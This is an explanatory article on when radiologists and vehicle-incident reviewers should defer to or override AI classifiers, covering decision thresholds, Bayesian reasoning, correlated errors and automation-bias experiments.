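# When human reviewers should defer to or override AI classifiers in medical imaging and autonomous-vehicle incidents

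## What do these models classify, and what is left to the human reviewer?

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Hospitals run classifiers on medical images to find possible disease. Companies with driverless cars or commercial fleets run them on sensor data to find collisions and near misses. Human reviewers check many of the outputs. They may be radiologists, incident analysts or remote assistance agents, who advise driverless vehicles from elsewhere. Reviewers defer to a classifier when they let its output stand and override it when they decide against that output.

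Most of what researchers know about these decisions comes from imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. There is less research on vehicles, and some of it concerns ordinary vans and trucks with human drivers.

### From mammogram to flag

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) reran past screens with a Google classifier in place of the second reader.

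The classifier takes four images, two standard views of each breast. One part computes a prediction for the whole case, and another draws boxes around possible lesions in each view. A third combines these results to score each box, and the highest box score becomes the case score. If that score passes the threshold, the output is "recall", and the reader sees the boxes that passed. The screen shows no scores, so a box that barely passed looks the same as one far above the threshold. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* describes other products that display a score on a scale of 1–10 or 0–100.

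People choose the threshold and can change it without retraining the model. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same Google classifier. They used each screening service's past cases to set a separate threshold for it, looking for the one that caught the most cancers within the workload the service could tolerate. When they later ran the software on new patients at two London services, they monitored the recall rate because nobody yet knew which women would turn out to have cancer. They aimed to keep that rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's, and reset the threshold after about two weeks.

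The mammography machine also affects how many cases a classifier flags. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that another classifier, using a single threshold, flagged 5.0% of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5% from another's. A radiologist who changes hospitals may therefore see a different rate of false alarms from the same software.

In the study by Warren and colleagues, the human readers who settled disagreements had information that the Google software lacked. They could look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the software does not analyse, and at the first reader's notes and sketches. Human readers also handled the cases that the software cannot process, such as women with implants or with more or fewer than four images.

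### Why most flags are false

At a given threshold, each case a classifier flags is either a true positive (TP) or a false positive (FP), and each remaining case is either a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN). The three basic measures of performance are calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
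- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: TP / (TP + FP).

A reviewer looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, and a product's sensitivity and specificity do not supply it on their own. It also depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of people who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

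Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1%, counting only the cancers found in the screening round. About 0.8% of the women had such a cancer. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people at different cancer rates; the 50% and 10% rows are hypothetical.

| Share with cancer | People with cancer | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
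|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,565 | 295 | 94% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 913 | 531 | 63% |
| 0.8% | 80 | 73 | 585 | 11% |

At the cancer rate found in real screening, eight in nine flags are false. The classifier is no less accurate than it was at 50% prevalence, but far more of the women are healthy, so the 5.9% of healthy women it wrongly flags outnumber the 91.3% of women with cancer it correctly flags. About 9,300 images are left unflagged, seven of them with cancer, so a reader who rechecks them all finds a missed cancer about once in every 1,300 images.

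Some research tests resemble the 50% row. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes one in which 60 of 120 chest radiographs showed malignant nodules. A radiologist should trust a flag far more in that test than on an ordinary screening list, even if the software is the same.

The measures also depend on which cancers are counted. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one, and cancers found at the next screening round. With these included, the same classifier at the same thresholds had a sensitivity of 54.1%. The human readers had also missed many of the cancers in this larger set. The share of flags that were correct rose to about one in seven, because some apparent false alarms were early detections of cancers diagnosed later.

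### From a jolt to an incident label

*VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent steps for a road event, using data from human-driven commercial vehicles with dashcams. A motion sensor in the dashcam measures acceleration and rotation 100 times a second, and software on the device saves a recording when acceleration crosses a preset limit. A strong forward or backward force suggests hard braking or hard acceleration, while a strong horizontal jolt in any direction suggests a shock. A group of machine-learning models on the company's servers then classifies the recording. Trained reviewers check the events classified as positive and a random sample of the negatives. They have both the video and the motion data, and they decide the label by three-way consensus.

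The reviewers add evidence from the video. Hitting a pothole, coupling a trailer or having a near miss can produce much the same spike as a collision. Bianconcini and colleagues define a near miss as a situation where the driver needs a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

Crashes are far rarer among these recordings than cancers are among mammograms. In 48 hours, about 123,000 vehicles produced 735,000 harsh-driving events, and reviewers confirmed 143 as crashes. A classifier with the mammography sensitivity and specificity above (91.3% and 94.1%) would find about 131 of those crashes and raise some 43,000 false flags, so only about one flag in 330 would be correct. That specificity is tolerable in screening but would be useless here. The count of 143 may be somewhat low, because reviewers looked only at the 1,000 events that the models ranked highest and would have missed any crash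 that every model scored low.

A further problem with vehicle labels is that their definitions vary. Bianconcini and colleagues label near misses as negatives. The *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) groups near-collisions with collisions as positives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, defines a crash for the companies it oversees in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Its definition covers any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and includes vehicles that contributed to an impact without touching anything. Bianconcini and colleagues would therefore count a harmless bump that NHTSA would not, but they would exclude a car whose sudden braking makes two others collide, which NHTSA would include. When an analyst overrides a label, the disagreement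 may be over the definition, which video evidence can't resolve.

### Where the reviewer sits in imaging

Radiology departments can place the reviewer in at least five positions, and the choice determines which of the classifier's errors anyone can catch.

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist reads the image with the software's output already on the screen. The radiologist makes the decision and can override the software in every case, but never forms an opinion without its suggestion. A department can instead have the radiologist read first and reveal the output afterwards. When the two disagree, the radiologist can override the software by keeping the original reading or defer to it by changing that reading. This requires a second look at some images.

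Double reading allows a third arrangement, in which the human and the classifier read each case independently and neither reviews the other's result. The human can override the classifier only after someone compares the two results.

That comparison happens in arbitration, a further human decision on the case. Warren and colleagues describe two rules in use at NHS centres. Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, so a woman whom both the human and the classifier would recall goes on to further tests without another opinion. Others arbitrate whenever either reader recommends recall, so the arbitrators can overrule the human and the classifier together. Under both rules, a case that both readers passed as normal gets no further review. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a variant that adds the classifier after two humans have finished. If they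 agree not to recall the patient but the classifier flags the case, an arbitrator reviews it.

Finally, the radiologist may read only the cases that the model passes on. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines how to set the threshold for such a "rule-out" device, which removes low-scoring mammograms from the reading list. The radiologist can still override the model when it flags a mammogram, but not when it clears one, because radiologists never see the cleared images.

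### Three settings on the road

Driverless vehicles also raise the question of what the vehicle should do before a human can review the classification. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, and some of these systems act on a classifier's output immediately. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes one. After an impact, the software in Cruise's driverless cars identified where the car had been hit, who else was involved and how severe the collision seemed, and the car then either pulled over or stayed put. No human checked the label before the car acted, so a wrong label led to the wrong manoeuvre, as happened when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

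Remote assistance involves a person while the trip is still under way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's agents do not watch vehicles continuously. They answer specific requests from the vehicle, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. This reverses the arrangement in imaging, where the software advises and the human decides. However, one Waymo vehicle followed mistaken advice and passed a stopped school bus. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on answers from seven companies.

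Other people review collisions afterward. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* tells riders that the vehicle notifies a support team when it detects a collision, that the team reviews and confirms the crash, and that risk and insurance staff later review every collision. NHTSA, the regulator, requires companies to report a crash within five days of receiving notice of it if, for example, somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Many lesser crashes go into monthly reports. The rule covers any crash in which the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must update their five-day reports when important facts change.

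Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a large language model to label crash reports from their written narratives. The labels covered the crash type, the severity, which vehicle struck the other and whether the driving system was engaged. The operating company writes the narrative, so a reviewer who checks the labels only against the text is relying on one party's account. Even a careful account can still leave the category unclear. Waymo (2024) used the term "possible impact" in a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about a cyclist who put a hand on a stationary car, backed up and fell over.

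### How long the reviewer has, and when the truth arrives

A mammogram doesn't have to be read immediately. At the two London services, Kelly and colleagues found a median of about two days between the screen and the first human reading, and a reader in doubt can consult a colleague. If the reader recalls the woman, further tests soon show whether the flag was right, but if the reader overrides a correct flag and doesn't recall her, the mistake may go unnoticed until symptoms appear or until the next screen three years later.

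How long a person has to review an autonomous vehicle's classifications depends on when the review takes place. No one has time to review those the vehicle acts on immediately. In remote assistance, the signal alone takes an average of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds or more each way, according to company figures in the report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and the agent still has to understand the scene. Many vehicles pull over if they don't get a timely answer. Analysts who review an incident afterwards have days and can replay it as often as they like.

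Video and damage can usually establish whether two vehicles touched. A near miss is harder to establish because no later event confirms it. The label depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the evasive manoeuvre, and simulating that alternative adds further assumptions. Reviewers can still remove plain errors. In *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026), they decide whether each candidate near miss at an intersection with roadside laser sensors was a true conflict or an artefact, such as a vehicle track that the software had split in two. This review establishes that the road users were where the data put them, but not how close they came to a crash.

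### Automation bias and automation neglect

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows it is wrong. A radiologist may act on a false alarm, recalling a woman because of a box on the screen even though her earlier mammograms show that the marked spot is harmless and hasn't changed for years. A reviewer can also pass an image with a visible tumour because the model didn't mark it. Knowable Magazine calls this second error "automation complacency" and reserves "bias" for trusting the machine's results too much in general, but in both, the reviewer follows the output against the evidence.

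Automation neglect is giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* uses a related term, algorithmic aversion, for mistrust of the software, and places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a scale, with well-judged reliance in the middle. The scale is useful but probably too simple, because the same radiologist could show both neglect and bias. A radiologist who is tired of false alarms could dismiss every box the software draws, yet search less carefully when it draws none.

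Counting overrides is not enough to identify either fault. With a positive predictive value of 11%, only about one flag in nine is correct, so a reviewer who overrides eight in nine may be doing the job perfectly, while one who accepts half of them is almost certainly recalling many healthy women. A single mistake is also weak evidence. The probability of disease that justifies a recall depends on how serious each kind of error is, and a reviewer who follows a wrong flag when nothing else in the case gives reason to doubt it is unlucky rather than biased.

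## When would a perfectly rational reviewer override the model?

### How likely is likely enough?

A reader who looks at a flagged mammogram risks either recalling a healthy woman or sending home a woman with cancer. Call the probability of cancer *p*, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN. If the reader recalls the woman, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because only a healthy woman can be a false alarm. If the reader doesn't recall her, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Recall is the better choice when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to

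*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so neither harm needs a unit. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2.0%, and it rises to 50% if the two are equally bad.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea in medicine to a 1975 article by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their version, which compares the expected utility of treating a patient with that of not treating. Utility is a number for how good the resulting state of health is. The cost of a miss is then the difference in utility between treating a sick patient and leaving that patient untreated, and the cost of a false alarm is the difference between leaving a healthy patient untreated and treating them. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*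 gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula with C_FN as the benefit and C_FP as the harm. Because the costs are differences, missing a cancer that doctors could treat equally well three years later has a low cost.

Thresholds differ widely between decisions. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used radiologists' decisions to infer how they weighed false alarms against misses. Their 227 participants read chest X-rays, estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. For the study's two main conditions, the typical radiologist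 acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of one third. A radiologist who applied that threshold to breast screening would override almost every flag, since only about one in nine flags is right even with a good classifier.

The same rule applies to vehicles, though the harms are different. A driverless car that has just hit something can stay put or pull over. Suppose, for illustration, that pulling over with a person trapped underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for no reason. The car should then stay put whenever the probability that someone is trapped exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Even if a well-calibrated classifier gives a 99% probability that nobody is trapped, the car should not move, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold.

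### A flag on an image that looks normal

To use the threshold, the reviewer needs the probability of cancer given everything available: how common cancer is, the model's output and the reviewer's own reading. Bayes' rule combines them. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

odds after both results = odds before × likelihood ratio of the model's result × likelihood ratio of the reader's result.

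A likelihood ratio is the share of women with cancer who get a particular result, divided by the share of women without cancer who get it. Multiplying the model's ratio by the reader's is valid only if their errors are independent. That means the reader misses the same share of cancers whether or not the model flagged them, and raises false alarms on the same share of women without cancer whether or not the model did.

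In an illustrative group of 100,000 women, 600 (0.6%) have cancer. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 540 of the 600 women with cancer and 4,970 of the 99,400 without. A flagged woman therefore has a 9.8% probability of cancer. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% looks at a flagged image and sees nothing wrong.

If the errors are independent, the reader misses 20% of the 540 cancers, or 108, and correctly passes 95% of the 4,970 healthy women, or about 4,720. The probability of cancer for a woman the reader passes is therefore 108 out of about 4,830, or 2.2%. The odds formula gives the same result, since 0.0060 × 18 × 0.21 is about 0.023, and odds of 0.023 are a probability of 2.2%.

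With a threshold of 2.0%, the reader should accept the flag and recall the woman, even though the reader sees nothing and she is almost 98% likely to be healthy. Overriding all 4,830 such flags would miss 108 cancers, which is as bad as 5,400 false alarms. Accepting them all would cause about 4,720 false alarms.

In the reverse disagreement, the reader sees something suspicious and the model doesn't flag the image. The reader catches 48 of the 60 cancers that the model missed but also raises about 4,720 false alarms among the healthy women the model cleared. A woman flagged only by the reader therefore has a 1.0% probability of cancer, so the reader should defer to the model and not recall her.

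In both disagreements, this reader does better by deferring to the model. But the example treats each reading as a yes or a no, while real findings vary in strength. In the example, the reader suspects cancer 16 times as often in women who have it as in healthy women. To justify a recall when the model has found nothing, a finding would have to be more than 31 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. A rational reader would therefore override the model for an obvious tumour, which would easily exceed that ratio, but not for a vague shadow.

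Small changes reverse the advice. If a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms rather than 50, the threshold rises to 2.4%, and the reader should override the flag. If 0.5% of the women have cancer rather than 0.6%, the probability of cancer falls to 1.9%, and the reader should also override. "Override when you disagree" can't be a sound rule, because the right response to the same image and flag can change from one town to another with the cancer rate.

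### Errors that overlap

The reviewer's and the model's errors are probably not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are, because both examine the same image. A large, dense tumour is easier for both to detect than a faint one.

Suppose that the reader catches 88% of the cancers that the model flags and only 8% of those it misses, so the reader's overall sensitivity is still 80%. Of the 540 cancers that the model flags, the reader now passes about 65 as normal, instead of 108. When the model flags an image and the reader sees nothing, the probability of cancer is 1.4%, and the reader should override the model.

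A reader who catches nearly all the cancers that the model flags has probably not missed one, so that reader's clear reading is stronger evidence that there is no cancer. With these two sensitivities, the share of flagged cancers that the reader catches must lie between about 78% and 89%. The right decision changes at 82.5%, which is within that range, so knowing both sensitivities exactly is not enough to decide whether a reader should override the model.

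Overlap in false alarms has the opposite effect. If the reader and the model mistake the same harmless marks for cancer, the reader will agree with many of the model's false flags. Fewer of the flags they disagree on will then belong to healthy women, so a larger share will be cancers. The table varies only the overlap, holding the costs and the overall accuracy of both the reader and the model fixed.

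| Model's correct flags that the reader also catches | Model's false flags that the reader passes as normal | Probability of cancer when only the model flags | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent) | 95% (independent) | 2.2% | Accept |
| 88% | 95% | 1.4% | Override |
| 80% (independent) | 70% | 3.0% | Accept |
| 88% | 70% | 1.8% | Override |

Clinical data show that reviewers' and models' errors can overlap substantially. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel growths with the help of a real AI tool. Before they saw its answer, they were wrong on 48% of the readings where the tool was wrong, but on only 14% of those where it was right. If the errors had been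 independent, both figures would have been about 23%. But these counts combine misses and false alarms, so we can't tell from them which row of the table is closest to the truth.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who treat overlapping evidence as independent show what economists call correlation neglect. For example, someone might read a story in two newspapers and feel doubly sure of it, when both copied it from the same agency.

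*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of patients have a disease. A doctor and a model each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% probability of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise the probability to 83.1%. But if half of the model's false alarms also fool the doctor, two flags mean a probability of only about 9%. A doctor who ignored this correlation might confidently start treating a patient who was about ten times as likely to be healthy as ill.

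In the screening example, correlation neglect leads the reader to defer wrongly. If the reader catches 88% of the cancers that the model flags but treats the model's errors and their own as independent, they estimate the probability of cancer at 2.2% instead of 1.4% and accept flags they should override.

Amin and colleagues' general model treats the evidence about a case as a large pool of small cues. The human has some of these cues and the AI has some, and the overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. A human with correlation neglect adds the AI's estimate to their own as if every cue behind it were new, and so counts the shared cues twice.

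The model measures evidence by its precision, which is higher when an estimate varies less around the truth. Let *b* be the precision of the background knowledge, *h* that of the human's evidence and *a* that of the AI's, and let *T* be their sum. The expected squared error of a human who uses the AI but neglects the overlap is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*².

The first term is the error that would remain if the evidence were independent, and the second is a penalty that grows with the overlap. Even this human benefits from any AI, however weak, when they already know less than half of its cues. Above one half, a weak AI increases the error because it adds little new evidence and gives old evidence extra weight. The next table applies the formula with *b* and *h* both set to 1 and an overlap of two thirds. Lower numbers are better.

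| Precision of the AI's evidence | Error of human alone | Error of AI alone | Error of human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In this setting, the human and AI together do better than either alone only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the human's. Below that range, the human should work without the AI, and above it, the AI does better without the human. If the overlap is high enough, no such range exists.

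In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and added a second parameter, the weight that the human gives to the AI. Trusting the AI too little can partly make up for correlation neglect, because a smaller weight on the AI's evidence also limits the double counting. A weak AI given full weight harms the human once the overlap passes one half, but at half weight the harm starts only at three quarters. Too little trust is still a poor substitute for good judgement, and it wastes much of a strong AI's value.

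Kong and colleagues tested their model on quiz questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with GPT-4o and a small Llama model as the assistants. They estimated overlaps of only about 0.07 and 0.13. A radiologist and a classifier studying the same X-ray probably share far more evidence, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists behave as if their own reading and the classifier's were independent.

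### When two judgements beat either one

On average, seeing the model's output can't make a perfectly rational reviewer's decisions worse, because the reviewer can always ignore it. If the reviewer and the model each have evidence the other lacks, the reviewer should do better than either would alone. But this requires knowing how the reviewer's results and the model's are related, not just how accurate each is.

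*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a strong version of this point. It assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases to which a party assigns a 70% probability turn out to be positive. The theorem covers every fixed rule for making a decision from the two probabilities, such as averaging them or siding with the more confident party. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, it will sometimes be less accurate than the less accurate party alone.

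The reason is that calibration holds across all of a party's cases, and the cases where the two parties disagree are an unusual subset. A reader who is right 95% of the time when 95% sure may be right far less often when the model disagrees. The theorem leaves one safe exception, because a calibrated party who is completely certain is always right. A service can therefore let one party decide and have the other correct only obvious errors.

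Campagner and colleagues worked out when a human and a model together are more accurate than either alone. If the final decision always follows the human and the model when they agree, the pair can gain only from disagreements. The pair is more accurate than the model if the human's overrides are right more often than wrong, and more accurate than the unaided human if the human's decisions to defer are right more often than wrong.

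Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven clinical studies. In the bowel-video study, the endoscopists' overrides were right 79% of the time, and accuracy reached 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the tool. In a study of knee scans with a simulated AI, radiologists' overrides were right only 46% of the time, and their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% on their own and 80% for the AI. In the four studies where the pair failed to beat both, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right. Outside medicine, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally make the right pattern of errors on forecasting tasks, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited effect.

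The results on accuracy do not apply directly to screening, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Maximizing it would mean recalling a patient only when the probability of cancer is above 50%. When the reader in the screening example accepts a flag on an image that looks normal, the recall is unnecessary about 98% of the time. Accepting these flags makes the reader less accurate but reduces the total harm. A service that judged its readers by accuracy alone would push them towards missing cancers.

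### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

The best reason to override a model is relevant information that it never had. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction.

In radiology, the missing information is often the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues describe a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. The model in their experiment used only the X-ray, while for some cases the radiologists also had the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

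This history brought the radiologists' probability estimates about 4% closer to the verdict of five chest specialists. The specialists had seen the history too, so part of the improvement may reflect shared information rather than better diagnosis. The model alone ranked a random diseased case above a random healthy one 85% of the time. When the researchers statistically combined its score with the radiologists' readings, that rose to 88%. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the model didn't, but the gain was modest.

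More information is useful only if it could change the decision, which it easily can in a close case. Suppose the reader can look up earlier mammograms for the 4,830 women whom the model flags and in whom the reader sees nothing. Suppose also, hypothetically, that the flagged mark was already there, unchanged, in 5% of the women with cancer and 50% of the healthy women. For women with an unchanged mark, the probability of cancer falls to 0.2%, and the reader should override the model. For the others it rises to 4.2%, and the reader should accept the flag. The total harm falls from about 4,720 false alarms to the equivalent of about 2,630, so the search is worthwhile unless the burden of each search exceeds about 0.4 of a false alarm.

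Lowering the model's probability because of the earlier images helps only if the model has not already used them. Otherwise, the reader counts the same evidence twice. Readers can also persuade themselves that an ordinary case is an exception. Unlike an excuse, a real broken-leg exception would be just as relevant if the reader had agreed with the model.

Reviewers also need to know how often the model errs on cases like the one in front of them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who decides whether to hand a task to a machine. The person can't tell some situations apart, so the best they can do is judge the machine by its average performance across the situations that look the same to them. If they have more detail about the case, they can use a more relevant average.

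The type of mammography machine is one such detail, and it can matter a lot, as with the classifier that flagged 5.0% of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5% from another's. If 0.6% of women have cancer and the classifier catches 90% of cancers on both manufacturers' machines, about 10.8% of its flags would be right on the first manufacturer's machines, but only 2.3% on the second's. If the reader from the example then sees nothing, and the reader's errors are independent of the classifier's, the probability of cancer falls to 2.5% on the first and 0.5% on the second. The reader should accept the flag in the first case and override it in the second. A reader who knew only the classifier's average performance would make the same decision in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them.

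### Can anyone know these numbers?

One objection is that no reader can do any of this at the screen. Readers don't know their own sensitivity, let alone how it changes when the model has flagged an image, and they have perhaps a minute or two to decide. Amin and colleagues concede that the ideal decision requires knowledge that people in most real settings are far from having. Doctors usually weigh benefits and harms by intuition instead.

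The objection shows that readers can't do the arithmetic themselves, but a screening service can do it for them. For a trial period, readers would record their own reading before seeing the model's output. The service would then link both results to later diagnoses and count the women with and without cancer in each of four groups: those flagged by both, by only the model, by only the reader, and by neither. The share with cancer among women whom only the model flagged is the probability that the reader needs. Calculating it from these counts requires no assumption of independence. Peng and colleagues conclude that when independence fails, any guarantee requires this kind of joint data.

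The service needs data on many cancers to tell whether its readers should override the model. In the example, 100,000 screens produce 540 cancers that the model flags. If readers catch 80% of them, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the service can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 82.5%, where the right decision changes. If readers catch 88%, the margin is about 2.7 points, and the service can be confident that overriding is right. For a subgroup a tenth of the size, such as women scanned on one type of machine, the margin at 80% grows to about 11 points. The service must also wait for the cancers that the reader dismissed, or that both the reader and the model missed, to be found. It may have to start again when the supplier updates the software.

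Mistakes do the least harm when the decision is closest. If readers actually catch 82% of the flagged cancers and the service wrongly tells them to override, the added harm equals that of about three missed cancers per 100,000 women screened.

Deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss is a value judgement that data can't settle, and individual readers are likely to make it differently. A service that openly sets one ratio for all its readers at least treats two women with the same images the same way.

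The result could be a short set of instructions. Readers might accept unexplained flags from one manufacturer's machines and override them on another's, unless earlier images or the woman's history gave them a reason the model could not have used. They could also reject obvious errors, such as a box around a metal clip from an old biopsy. If they recorded their reason for each exception, the service could later check which kinds had been right.

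## Do reviewers trust the model too much or too little?

Such instructions would be unnecessary if reviewers already gave the model the right weight. Experiments can test this because the experimenters know the right answer to every case and can count how often people follow bad advice or reject good advice. The results seem to conflict. In two experiments on mammograms, even experienced radiologists did much worse when the advice was wrong. In a larger experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists gave a model that outperformed most of them only a fraction of the weight it deserved. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medical imaging, and none of it comes from people who review vehicle incidents.

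### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an early experiment and the best known, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, although the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

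| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch expressed surprise that the system swayed even highly experienced radiologists. They resisted it better than less experienced radiologists did, but there were only five of them, so the estimate of how much better is rough.

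Harder images probably don't explain a fall of about 60 percentage points. But the radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so the fall doesn't mean that the suggestions overturned 60% of correct opinions. The scale is also demanding, because a rating in the neighbouring category counts as wrong even if it would not have changed the patient's care.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice and the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label, so the AI label may not have mattered much.

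A stricter test records each person's opinion before the advice arrives, then counts only the correct opinions that wrong advice overturns. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. The advice improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time it turned a correct estimate into a wrong one. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. The experts made half of their estimates under time pressure. This didn't make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

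These rates are far lower than the drops in the mammography experiment, partly because the measures differ. Under the stricter measure, wrong advice does not count as harmful if the person was already wrong.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

Dratsch and colleagues' simulated system rated every image, so their experiment couldn't show whether readers trusted the absence of a mark too much.

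*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. An eye tracker followed their gaze as they read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same images with a commercial tool from Lunit that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many images on which the tool failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

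The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the tool missed. Their eyes also paused on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected tumours to this reduced search. Reduced search probably explains only part of the effect, since a 6% drop in pauses is small next to the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

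More surprisingly, readers became better at clearing the healthy women whom the tool had wrongly flagged. Their median specificity on these images rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. The images were clearly difficult, and human and machine errors overlapped heavily, since the typical unaided reader had wanted to recall about four in five of these women.

The tool's scores may explain the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool drew three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the tool, but only two did with it. A reader who is already suspicious may find a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. The Google classifier that Warren and colleagues tested shows no scores, so its marks might not have this effect.

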